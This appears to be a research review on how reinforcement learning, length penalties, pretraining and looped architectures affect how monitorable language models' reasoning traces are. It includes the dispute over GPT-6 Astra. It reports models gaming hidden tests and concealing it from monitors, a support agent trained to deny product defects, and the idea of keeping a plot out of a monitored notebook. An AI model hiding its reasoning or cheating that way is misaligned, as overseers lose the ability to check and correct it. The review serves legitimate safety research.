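|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 82.9% | 35.6% | 78.3% |
| Ukrainian problems, no remedy | 70.9% | 0.3% | 47.6% | 5.6% |
| Less random sampling (temperature 0.8) | 65.6% | 81.2% | 37.4% | 81.0% |
| No sampling of improbable tokens (top-p 0.8) | 64.2% | 81.9% | 35.8% | 83.2% |
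| Ukrainian and Korean problems | 72.1% | 0.0% | 42.0% | 6.9% |
| Problems in four languages, including English | 63.5% | 79.6% | 33.2% | 77.5% |

Making sampling less random kept the traces in Ukrainian because the model rarely produced English. But it reduced the accuracy gain by about a third on school problems and by 85% on harder ones. Training in four languages left the model slightly worse on the harder problems than before reinforcement learning. A language-consistency reward like DeepSeek's worked better than restricting the sampling. It prevented almost all of the switch to English, but also reduced the accuracy gain.

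The switch didn't always happen. The same Llama model gained 7.4 points on Chinese school problems while 94% of its words stayed Chinese, presumably because it already reasoned fairly well in that language. The difficulty of the problems also mattered. A small Qwen model trained on Korean school problems kept 94% of its words in Korean, but the share fell to 14.5% when the researchers added harder problems. In *Think Natively* (2025), another small model trained without the paper's language reward became more accurate and answered every question in English.

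Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, controlled the language without retraining. They started the trace with a sentence in the user's language saying that the model would think in that language, and let the model continue. For a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, this raised the share of traces in the requested language from 46% to 98% across 11 languages, but accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. On much easier school problems, the share rose from 94% to 99% and accuracy rose from 70.2% to 71.7%. Further training of a smaller model on as few as 100 examples also helped it keep to the requested language, but lowered its accuracy too.

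### When mixing languages helps

Whether a model reasons best when it can use any language depends on the model and the problem. Li, Xin and colleagues blocked a Qwen reasoning model from producing English words when it answered questions in Chinese. Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. Sometimes an English term was shorter or clearer. For example, "undefined" is one token, while its Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. But on problems from the Chinese university entrance examination, the same restriction improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that the model had been trained on many such problems in Chinese, so switching to English made it less accurate.

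Wang and colleagues instead allowed models only one script in the trace while they solved logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. With questions in Hindi, forcing the Latin alphabet improved accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to unrestricted reasoning. With questions in English, French or Chinese, the models did about as well when restricted to the question's own script as with no restriction, and considerably worse when restricted to a different one. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only the better of the two.

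In most of these cases, mixing languages raised accuracy when it let the model use a language it reasoned well in, and lowered it when it moved the model away from that language.

The nine points that Qi and colleagues' model lost on AIME are not an estimate of how much accuracy a model would lose by keeping an English trace in plain English. A model forced from English into Ukrainian loses access to much of what it learned in pretraining, because far more of the text was in English. Pretraining included no comparable body of text in a private code. If a model has come to use "watchers" to mean a hidden grading program, writing "the grading program" instead doesn't require it to reason in a language it knows less well, though it may need a few more tokens and may have to unlearn a habit.

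The timing of the restriction also matters. Blocking words in a finished model interrupts habits its training relied on, whereas a reward during training gives the model a chance to adapt. That may be one reason DeepSeek saw only a slight loss.

The Ukrainian experiment shows how quickly outcome reward can change a trace's language when another language works better. But the reward moved the trace toward the language the model was best at, which for most current models is English.

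### What a length penalty removes

Shorter traces take less compute to produce and can be easier to read, but they can also leave out steps a reader needs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured both effects by training OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty on graduate-level science questions.

The model wrote eight responses to each question, and the length penalty applied only if all eight were right. Responses up to the median length kept their full reward of 1. For longer responses, the deduction rose linearly with length, reaching 1 for the longest. If the median was 600 tokens and the longest response had 1,000, an 800-token response received a reward of 0.5 and the longest received 0.

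After 200 training steps, the median trace had shrunk from 681 tokens to 230. A language model then graded traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether the trace contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. Anwar and colleagues multiplied the two grades and took the square root to get a monitorability score.

| Steps with the length penalty | Accuracy, science (GPQA) | Monitorability, science | Accuracy, mathematics (AIME) | Monitorability, mathematics |
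|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4% | 3.79 | 77.9% | 3.87 |
| 100 | 46.5% | 3.62 | 60.8% | 3.73 |
| 200 | 44.3% | 3.48 | 58.8% | 3.63 |

The monitorability score fell moderately, considering that the model wrote only a third as much. Accuracy fell much more on the mathematics competition, although the training included no competition problems. The model had apparently learned to be brief on science questions and was then too brief on problems that needed more work. Without the penalty, its longer traces were easier to monitor and more often led to correct answers, but they took more computation. A gentler penalty might reduce monitorability and accuracy less.

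OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* also finds that longer traces are typically easier to monitor, and it lists length penalties among the reasons monitorability may decline. But allowing longer traces doesn't always help. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can make traces more monitorable even when monitorability isn't rewarded. Training with a higher limit on trace length sometimes reduced this benefit, even as performance improved. The researchers attribute much of the benefit to the model settling into a narrower set of reasoning patterns, which a higher limit might hinder.

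### Text that a weaker model can check

A more direct approach is to reward a model for writing what a weaker reader can verify. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with solutions to school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A larger model, the prover, learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers also trained the prover to write convincing wrong solutions, which they used to make the verifier harder to fool.

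People working under a time limit became better at judging the prover's honest solutions, although only the small model had taken part in the training. The prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it would have from a reward for correct answers alone. This is one of the largest accuracy losses measured for making plain English text more legible, but the models were older and the result may not hold for current ones.

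Later researchers applied the same idea to traces by rewarding a model when a monitor reading its trace reached the right verdict. Anwar and colleagues describe the gains in earlier work of this kind as limited and inconsistent. One possible reason is that a right-or-wrong signal gives the model little information about how to improve its trace. The method also needs examples of the behavior the monitor should detect, so researchers can't use it to prepare for problems that nobody has anticipated.

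### Traces that predict the output

Anwar and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by rewarding traces for being informative about what the model does next, without using a monitor or labels for good or bad behavior. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper by much of the same team, had added this kind of reward to ordinary reinforcement learning to protect traces during training. The newer method is a separate stage after reinforcement learning, and it can also repair traces that have already become less informative.

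For each question $x$, the model writes $n$ traces, $z_1$ to $z_n$, each followed by an output, $o_1$ to $o_n$. The reward for the $i$-th pair is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\bar p_i}, \qquad \bar p_i = \frac{p(o_i \mid x, z_1) + \dots + p(o_i \mid x, z_n)}{n}$$

Here $L_i$ is the number of tokens in the output, and $\bar p_i$ is the output's probability after a trace, averaged over all the traces for that question. The logarithm compares the output's probability after its own trace with this average. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the three others. The average is 0.3, so the logarithm is $\log(0.8/0.3)$, or about 0.98. If the output is equally probable after every trace, the logarithm is zero, because reading the trace doesn't help to predict it.

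The method concentrates on the least informative traces. Within each group, the best quarter of traces all get the same reward, so making the clearest traces even clearer doesn't increase their reward.

On its own, this reward would permit a private code. A model could learn to write "blue" before every refusal and "green" before every answer, and those words would predict its behavior perfectly. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far the output after a given trace may move from what the original model would have produced after the same trace. This discourages giving words new meanings, because a trace has to lead the original model to roughly the same output. The original model's role is similar to that of the frozen English listener in the game with four objects. Like a KL penalty, though, the limit preserves whatever meanings the original model has, including odd ones.

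### Three damaged models

The researchers tested the method on three models whose traces earlier training had made less informative. One was GPT-OSS-120B trained with the length penalty. For this model, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On the mathematics competition it recovered 24%, and accuracy rose from 58.8% to 64.2%, still far below the original 77.9%. The 56% figure is uncertain because it implies a score of about 3.66, while another comparison in the paper lists 3.47 for what appears to be the same model, perhaps because the grading differed.

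Another was a 7-billion-parameter programming model trained under pressure from a monitor. It often passed the visible tests with code that failed the hidden ones, and its traces seldom revealed this. The last was a version of GPT-OSS-120B playing a customer support agent. It had learned from invented documents to deny product defects and to reveal less about this in its traces.

| Model and training | Misbehavior | Share of it that a monitor caught |
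|---|---|---|
| Programming, before repair | 86.3% | 1.4% |
| Programming, information reward alone | 10.7% | 54.5% |
| Programming, information reward with the limit | 26.6% | 37.4% |
| Customer support, before repair | 55.6% | 39.5% |
| Customer support, information reward alone | 0% | – |
| Customer support, information reward with the limit | 24.5% | 93.1% |

With the limit, cheating that the monitor missed fell from about 85% to about 17% of the programming model's attempts. The support agent's undetected denials fell from about 34% to 2% of the cases with a defect.

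The information reward alone made the programming model less useful, although it looks better in the table. 20.7% of the model's programs passed all the tests, compared with 48.6% when the limit applied. The monitor also wrongly flagged 20.1% of its honest attempts, compared with 3.9% with the limit. Results varied widely between the three runs that used the information reward alone.

Anwar and colleagues checked whether the programming model's words had kept their meaning. They had the version from before the repair write code using the repaired model's traces. It solved 47.6% of the problems, almost the same as the repaired model's 48.2%. The improvement therefore came from writing different traces, not from interpreting the same words in a new way. This resembles the frozen-copy test that could help settle the debate about o3, although the frozen copy here came from after the damage.

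The method also helped when applied to undamaged models. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting from part of a trace whether a model's response would be safe. For example, one monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe responses, rose from 60.5% to 70.2% on one set. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on science and mathematics hardly changed or improved slightly.

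The main drawback was longer traces. With the looser of two limits, GPT-OSS-120B's average trace on science questions grew from 71 sentences to 115. A smaller version's traces nearly doubled in length on questions about everyday ethics. The training also reduced cheating. That change was welcome here, but a developer who only wants to make a model's reasoning visible may not want to change its behavior.

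A trace can be informative without being faithful. One that states its conclusion in the first line and then adds a made-up justification would predict the output very well. Anwar and colleagues therefore looked for passages that clearly changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On science questions, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's traces with at least one such passage rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

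All three damaged models were built in a lab, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether the improvement survives further training on other rewards. That test matters because, in the translation game, seeded iterated learning protected the agents' English only while it continued.

### When a grader reads the trace

The main objection to rewarding readable traces is that a model can earn the reward by writing a clear account that leaves out what determined its answer. If a model copies its answer from a hint, for example, a grader looking for clear reasoning may well prefer a neat derivation to a trace that admits the copying. Training will then make such derivations more common, which would make traces easier to read but less faithful to how the model reached its answers.

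The risk depends on what the grader scores. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward counts words by language, so it doesn't penalize a model for admitting to a shortcut in English. But a grader that judges the content of a trace can discourage the model from admitting it. In R1's later training, DeepSeek's helpfulness reward applied only to the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, while its safety reward judged the whole response, including the trace. Scoring the trace could catch harmful content there, but it could also teach the model to leave such content out.

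In 2026, OpenAI used a new system that searches training runs for this kind of pressure and found that it had applied it accidentally. Language models that graded responses during reinforcement learning had access to the reasoning traces of several models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the samples.

OpenAI concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably not substantial. The grader gave similar scores whether or not it saw the trace, and monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got a similar monitorability score. In separate experiments, it deliberately put pressure on traces, and none of the amounts of training it tried were enough to change the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model had.

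Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accidental grading had raised about deploying these models. The evidence rules out a large, easily measured effect, but not a rare and serious one.

For example, suppose that a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected traces and the grader marked down only those traces. That would be 15 samples per million. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its average monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%. Leading models' training runs are so large that even a tiny fraction of one may involve more reinforcement learning than most published experiments on the subject.

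The reviewer also warned against focusing only on keeping graders away from traces, because imitation of older models and spillover from training on replies may well matter more. A commenter on the review added that imitation could be harmful even if the older model's traces were honest, because it might teach the new model that a trace should look nice. If so, cleaned examples like DeepSeek's would carry the same risk, even though no grader had to see them during reinforcement learning.

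## Can a trace stay in English while the reasoning moves elsewhere?

In the translation game, the listener never saw the French caption and could learn about the photo only from the speaker's English message, so the speaker couldn't succeed by sending nothing. A reasoning model, however, has access to the question throughout. If it can work out the answer internally, it can leave the trace short or empty and still earn the full outcome reward. The agent experiments could therefore show how a message's language drifts, but not how the message becomes unnecessary.

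### How a model reasons without writing

Most current language models are transformers, which choose each token by passing the text through a stack of layers, each working on the results of the one below. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that researchers call the amount of thinking a model can do in one pass its "depth". If a problem needs more thinking than one pass allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result and use it in the next pass.

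A model can also reuse internal results from earlier tokens, but each layer can read only what the layers below it produced for those tokens. An unwritten chain of calculations therefore can't have more steps than the model has layers. A longer chain has to pass through a token the model has written.

Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer performs one step, and a problem takes 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before. The model needs ten passes, so it has to write nine intermediate notes before the answer.

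Better pretraining can reduce this number without changing the layers. To multiply 17 by 24, a weaker model might write "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408", while a model that has learned to do such multiplications in one pass writes only "408". If better pretraining taught the model to solve the 1,000-step problem in 500 steps, it would need only four notes.

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. This adds steps without adding layers, which gets more performance out of a smaller model.

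| Design | Steps per token | Passes for a 1,000-step problem | Written notes before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, each run once | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| Half the layers run twice | 150 | 7 | 6 |
| All the layers run twice | 200 | 5 | 4 |
| All the layers run ten times | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| As many loops as the problem needs | No limit | 1 | 0 |

Real layers don't perform neat single steps, and real traces are far longer than these minimums. But the count shows that a small, fixed number of loops lets the model write less, though it still has to write when a problem is long enough. Open-ended latent reasoning removes that requirement, because the model can keep updating its internal state for as many steps as the problem needs and write only the answer. Researchers often call this "neuralese".

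Open-ended latent reasoning would also let the model pass more information from one step to the next. One token from a vocabulary of 128,256, the size Meta used for its coding model, carries at most 17 bits. An internal state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold up to 65,536 bits. Pretraining would not make those numbers readable, because the natural language prior that helps keep ordinary traces in English applies only to the words a model writes.

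### Reinforcement learning and model size

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarizes a study of which stages of training make models harder to monitor. The company built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. In some, OpenAI changes the task, for example by adding a hint, and a monitor judges whether the change affected the model's answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a math problem that requires particular theorems, and the monitor tries to identify which steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor predicts a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

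OpenAI applied these tests at different points in two of its largest reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. The company had identified several ways the training might reduce monitorability, including limits on trace length and random drift, but concluded that reinforcement learning at that scale did not materially do so. It cautioned that it had tested only two runs and that much larger ones might behave differently.

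This result suggests that the traces still contained the information the monitor needed. Their wording could still have drifted, since a monitor may be able to interpret odd words that would puzzle a person.

Model size had a clearer effect. OpenAI pretrained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times as much computation as the smallest, and trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It then varied how much each model wrote. In general, a small model that wrote a lot was easier to monitor than a large model that wrote little but solved about as many problems. A larger model does more computation for every token, so more of its reasoning can take place inside the network.

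A developer could therefore deploy a smaller model and let it write more. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slightly lower capability a "monitorability tax". Its size is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

OpenAI also tried to recover information that a trace had left out. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint. Monitors did better when they could read the new trace the model wrote in response, especially if the original trace was short. Reading only the model's reply helped them less. The original traces had evidently omitted some relevant information that the models could still produce when asked. OpenAI calls these results preliminary because it tried only a few ways of asking.

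### Better pretraining makes traces less necessary

In November 2026, OpenAI researchers returned to the subject with newer models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of pretraining, architecture, training on text written by other models, and reinforcement learning. They measured monitorability indirectly, through how well a model solves problems without a trace and how well it can control what it writes in its trace.

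The researchers found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improved models' ability to reason without a trace, while reinforcement learning and model-written training data could increase a model's control over its trace. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers make them more intelligent. They acknowledged that both measures are imperfect stand-ins. A model that could solve a problem without writing may still write out every step.

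The study measures pretraining quality by perplexity, which was also used to check the English of Facebook's bargaining bots. A model with lower perplexity predicts human text better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, because developers compute it on the raw pretrained model.

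OpenAI has published perplexity figures for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity was falling about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

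Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reinforcement learning and other post-training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may be partly an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

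If the curve is roughly right, it helps explain why the evidence changed. The 2025 study appeared near the end of a long period in which reinforcement learning grew and pretraining barely improved, and it found that monitorability was holding up. The clear decline came with models released after pretraining started to improve. We would expect this if pretraining does more than reinforcement learning to make traces unnecessary.

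However, the newer models also had more reinforcement learning, different training data and, in some cases, a different architecture. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently do better without a trace, but a correlation across successive models can't by itself separate the effect of pretraining from that of other improvements made at the same time. OpenAI's 2025 experiment complements this evidence because all the models in that family had the same reinforcement learning tasks.

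### The effect of reinforcement learning on control

A model's control over its trace shows how far its writing can depart from its reasoning. Suppose a model is told to solve a mathematics problem without writing any numbers in its trace. It can follow the rule and still answer correctly only if it can do the arithmetic internally. Otherwise, it will either break the rule or get the answer wrong.

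In March 2026, OpenAI reported that larger models had more control over their reasoning traces, but that this control fell quickly with more training after pretraining. This was reassuring because it suggested that reinforcement learning tied traces more closely to the reasoning. In November, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect.

Part of the reason is GPT-6 Astra's control over its traces. According to its system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Astra controlled 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and the still older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 position paper on monitorability and later worked at OpenAI, said that Astra's control had grown during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. He also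 said that across several generations, control was strongly correlated with the ability to solve problems without a trace.

Reinforcement learning may therefore contribute to the problem without making any trace harder to read. Possibly it teaches models to follow instructions about their traces, but only once they no longer need the whole trace to solve the task. The correlation Korbak described fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

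### How much a model can do without a trace

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute anticipated when it warned of the problem in May.

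One way to measure the trend is the time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. AISI estimated that Astra's time horizon on mathematics without a trace was about 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* puts the time horizon expected from the model's general capabilities at only 5 to 9 minutes. AISI warned that it had little time for the tests and that its estimate might be too high, because Astra could have seen some of the problems during training.

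*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tried to measure the same ability on a broader set of 37 benchmarks, but many were too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, whereas GPT-5.5 had done so on four.

Near-perfect scores make a time horizon hard to estimate because researchers find it by fitting a curve. A common choice is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T)^k}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $T$ is the time horizon, and $k$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose every task takes four minutes and the model solves 98% of them. The time horizon is then 196 minutes if $k = 1$, 28 minutes if $k = 2$, and about 15 minutes if $k = 3$. Researchers can't tell from these easy tasks which value of $k$ is right, so they need longer tasks that the model sometimes fails.

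The post therefore gives a wide range for Astra, from 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. The range includes AISI's figure and would still mean the ability is growing faster than before. Even 8 minutes is long enough for a person to read a short function, spot a flaw and decide what to do about it.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth. An unnamed source with knowledge of the model's development said the technique improved performance but would reveal less of the model's thinking.

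The report alarmed researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if it was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. That line came partly from a 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote that paper.

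Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If GPT-4 performed 100 steps per token, Astra would perform at most 200. This limit rules out open-ended latent reasoning and implies that Astra still has to write while working through long problems.

News accounts differ on how much more OpenAI confirmed. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Hashim writes that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence, and that OpenAI answered a request for details by pointing back to his post. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) writes that OpenAI disputed the original report but acknowledged that Astra writes out its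 reasoning less often than earlier models, which the company said was unintentional. None of the three writers says how many layers Astra loops or how many times.

OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability mainly to other causes. Pachocki discusses them in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published a few days after the release and quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Models now work in more complex settings, where their reasoning is mixed with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and improved pretraining has made them much more capable when they don't write a reasoning trace.

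Some critics softened their view after Pachocki's reply. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "great news" that the increase in hidden depth seemed minor. Another researcher, who posts as xuan, had already argued that looping a few times is much like adding a few layers, and that only around 100 passes per token would justify the strongest fears.

Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, argued that OpenAI could now greatly increase the recurrence. In the table above, a developer who goes from two loops to ten removes the last need for written notes, and each added loop may improve performance. OpenAI says it won't accept a loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model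 is aligned, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

*Astra is hard to monitor* also doubts OpenAI's explanation. It argues that monitorability dropped too much for the gain in capability to be the only cause. Other possible causes are looping, accidental pressure on the traces, and pretraining data that now includes many descriptions of companies monitoring traces. Wang, Low and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve how well models reason without writing a trace, which gives some support to the suspicion about looping.

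OpenAI could settle much of this by pretraining two smaller models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and comparing what each can do without a trace. Both sides have some reason to hope that looping is the cause, because a company can stop using loops but is unlikely to give up better pretraining.

### Fluent traces with little in them

On this evidence, improvements in pretraining are probably a bigger threat to useful traces than reinforcement learning is. Reinforcement learning can change the vocabulary of traces, as it did with o3, and a length penalty can remove steps. But better pretraining also lets a model skip steps it used to write, and developers pursue better pretraining for its own sake.

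Most methods that protect the wording would not help. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward gives the maximum score to a trace that consists of "This is straightforward". A KL penalty only weakly discourages a model from writing near-empty traces more often than its reference model does. If the reference model writes near-empty traces 1% of the time and the trained model almost always does, the penalty is about $4.6\beta$, or 0.0046 with DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001. A reference model with the same strong pretraining may already write such traces often, which would make the penalty even smaller.

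Anwar and colleagues' information reward comes closer. But if the model computes the answer internally and gives the same short answer after every trace, every trace gets zero reward, whether it contains a full derivation or nothing.

Legibility grades can also miss absent reasoning, because a trace with no reasoning in it can be very easy to follow. Roytburg and colleagues' test with a weaker model exposes missing steps better. So does a grade for coverage, although the grader has to work out which steps should be there.

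A model still needs its trace for work beyond its unwritten time horizon. A software task that takes a person a day is far longer than any estimate of that horizon for Astra. But the part an overseer most needs to see may be much shorter, such as a decision to use a password the model found in a file. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares this to a revolutionary who keeps a notebook that the secret police will read. The revolutionary can fill it with true and useful notes on train times and the price of eggs while keeping the plot in their head.

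## How well do the agent experiments and explicit forecasts predict what has happened?

The agent experiments were better suited to predicting changes in wording than to predicting near-empty traces like some of Astra's. Since 2025, researchers and forecasting sites have also made direct predictions about reasoning traces, some with dates.

### How the two settings differ

In both the games and the training of many reasoning models, the reward depends on the result, not the wording. The other conditions differ, and some of these differences make drift more likely while others make it less likely.

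| Feature | Agent experiments | Reasoning models | Risk of drift, compared with the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of the text | Usually a partner that learns along | The model itself | Higher |
| Earlier language training | Small collections of talks, captions or dialogues | Trillions of tokens | Much lower |
| Length of the text | About a dozen words in the translation game | Hundreds to many thousands of tokens | Higher |
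| Pressure to be brief | Usually none | A length penalty in some recipes | Higher where there is a penalty |
| Number of tasks | Usually one | Many | Somewhat lower |
| Amount of reward training | Up to 200,000 updates on short captions | 10,400 updates for R1-Zero, on far longer texts | Probably higher, and rising as runs grow |
| Need for the text | The partner can't succeed without it | The model also sees the question | Lower for private codes, higher for missing reasoning |

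Words change meaning more slowly when a separate agent has to understand them. When the speaker in Lee and colleagues' translation game first wrote "punk" for "child", the listener had to guess what it meant, and a wrong guess lowered the reward. In a reasoning model, later steps can use the internal results computed while writing a word, as well as the word itself. If the model writes "hence" just after detecting an error, later steps can pick up the error from those results, so "hence" can lose its usual meaning without making the answer much worse. However, the same parameters also produce the replies people read, so a strange use of "hence" might appear there and lower the reward.

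The language prior is probably the biggest difference. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* quotes an argument from Google DeepMind researchers that a model trained to predict human text should use words as people do, because doing so helped it predict. Liao and colleagues' result with GPT-3.5 fits this argument. The model trained by bargaining with itself and still became easier for people to bargain with, whereas Facebook's much smaller bots had drifted from human language.

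But a misused word is less likely to lower the reward in a long trace than in a short caption. The word makes up 8% of a 12-word caption and only 0.02% of a 5,000-word trace, and a model writing a long trace can often correct the mistake by checking its work.

Varied tasks probably protect reasoning models less than they protected Jacob and colleagues' agents, because a reasoning model can use the question to decide which meaning applies. On easy problems, seeing the question also removes a reason to invent a code and a reason to write anything informative.

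A strong prior slows drift, but outcome reward doesn't reverse a harmless change once it has happened. A reasoning model's language may therefore change more slowly than the agents' language did in the experiments, but in much the same direction.

### Predictions that follow from the experiments

The main findings of the agent experiments imply predictions about how reasoning models behave, though nobody ran the experiments to make such forecasts. The evidence so far supports some of these predictions more than others.

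| Finding in the experiments | Record in reasoning models |
|---|---|
| Reward alone causes drift | Partly borne out |
| Text can stay fluent while its meaning shifts | Borne out, mainly in OpenAI's models |
| Human examples in the training mix protect the language | Partly borne out |
| Training on many tasks protects meaning | Untested |
| Constraints on language can improve task performance | Contradicted in most tests |

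Reward has changed the language of traces in several models. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, Meta's coding model began to produce more gibberish late in training, and o3 gave familiar words new uses. But these changes are much smaller than those in the agent experiments. Lee and colleagues' speaker lost more than half its English score, and people reading the private code in Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game did no better than guessing. OpenAI found no material loss of monitorability in two of its largest reinforcement learning runs. In the experiments, though, reward didn't always damage language, and in one small game it improved the agents' use of the correct words.

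The finding about fluency has held up best. In 2019, "punk" replaced "child" in otherwise recognizable sentences, and o3 came to use "watchers" to mean an outside grader in much the same way. The evidence comes mostly from one company, which has also let outsiders read and describe the most traces. Other developers' models may have similar habits that nobody outside those companies has seen.

The evidence on human examples is harder to interpret because developers use them differently. DeepSeek trained R1 to imitate cleaned-up traces before reinforcement learning and found R1's traces easier to read than R1-Zero's. But in Lowe and colleagues' photo game, human examples preserved the language much better when the agents kept returning to them. Meta's recipe is closer to that schedule, since a third of its final training data was examples to imitate, though Meta also needed a filter against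 gibberish. No published run shows the sudden late collapse that Lu and colleagues saw, but few developers publish enough detail to reveal one.

No one has trained matched reasoning models, some on a single task and others on many, and then compared what their words mean. The closest test was about which language a model reasons in. Training a small Llama model on problems in several languages only sometimes kept it reasoning in Ukrainian. That result is little help in predicting whether the word "watchers" would keep its meaning.

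Constraints raised the German score in every version of the translation game that included a fluency reward. In reasoning models, constraints have usually reduced performance. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward slightly lowered programming scores, and OpenAI's prover gained only half as much accuracy when a small verifier also had to rate its solutions as correct. Exceptions include Hindi logic puzzles, which models solved better when restricted to the Latin alphabet.

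### The warnings of 2025

The position paper by Korbak and colleagues gives no probabilities or dates, so it can't be proved wrong the way a dated forecast can. But it lists changes in training that might make traces harder to monitor, and that list can be compared with what has happened.

Korbak and colleagues thought that scaling up reinforcement learning with outcome rewards might make reasoning traces less legible. In earlier training, nearly all the pressure on a model came from text that people had written or judged, and outcome reward has no such connection to people. They supported the warning with Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game and a 2022 paper that Korbak co-wrote. A forecaster who counts both the agent experiments and this warning as separate reasons to expect drift is therefore partly counting the same evidence twice.

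Korbak and colleagues also warned against scoring traces directly, whether to shorten them, improve their style or remove offensive content. The effect depends heavily on the amount of pressure. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, a length penalty and pressure from a monitor each made traces less informative. But OpenAI's accidental grading of a small share of traces had no clear effect.

Pressure can also reach a trace indirectly, because the same parameters produce both the trace and the graded reply. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) includes this among the possible causes researchers have raised, and adds one missing from the 2025 list. A misspecified reward, meaning one that favors something other than what the developer wants, can make the trace less monitorable even if nobody scores the trace.

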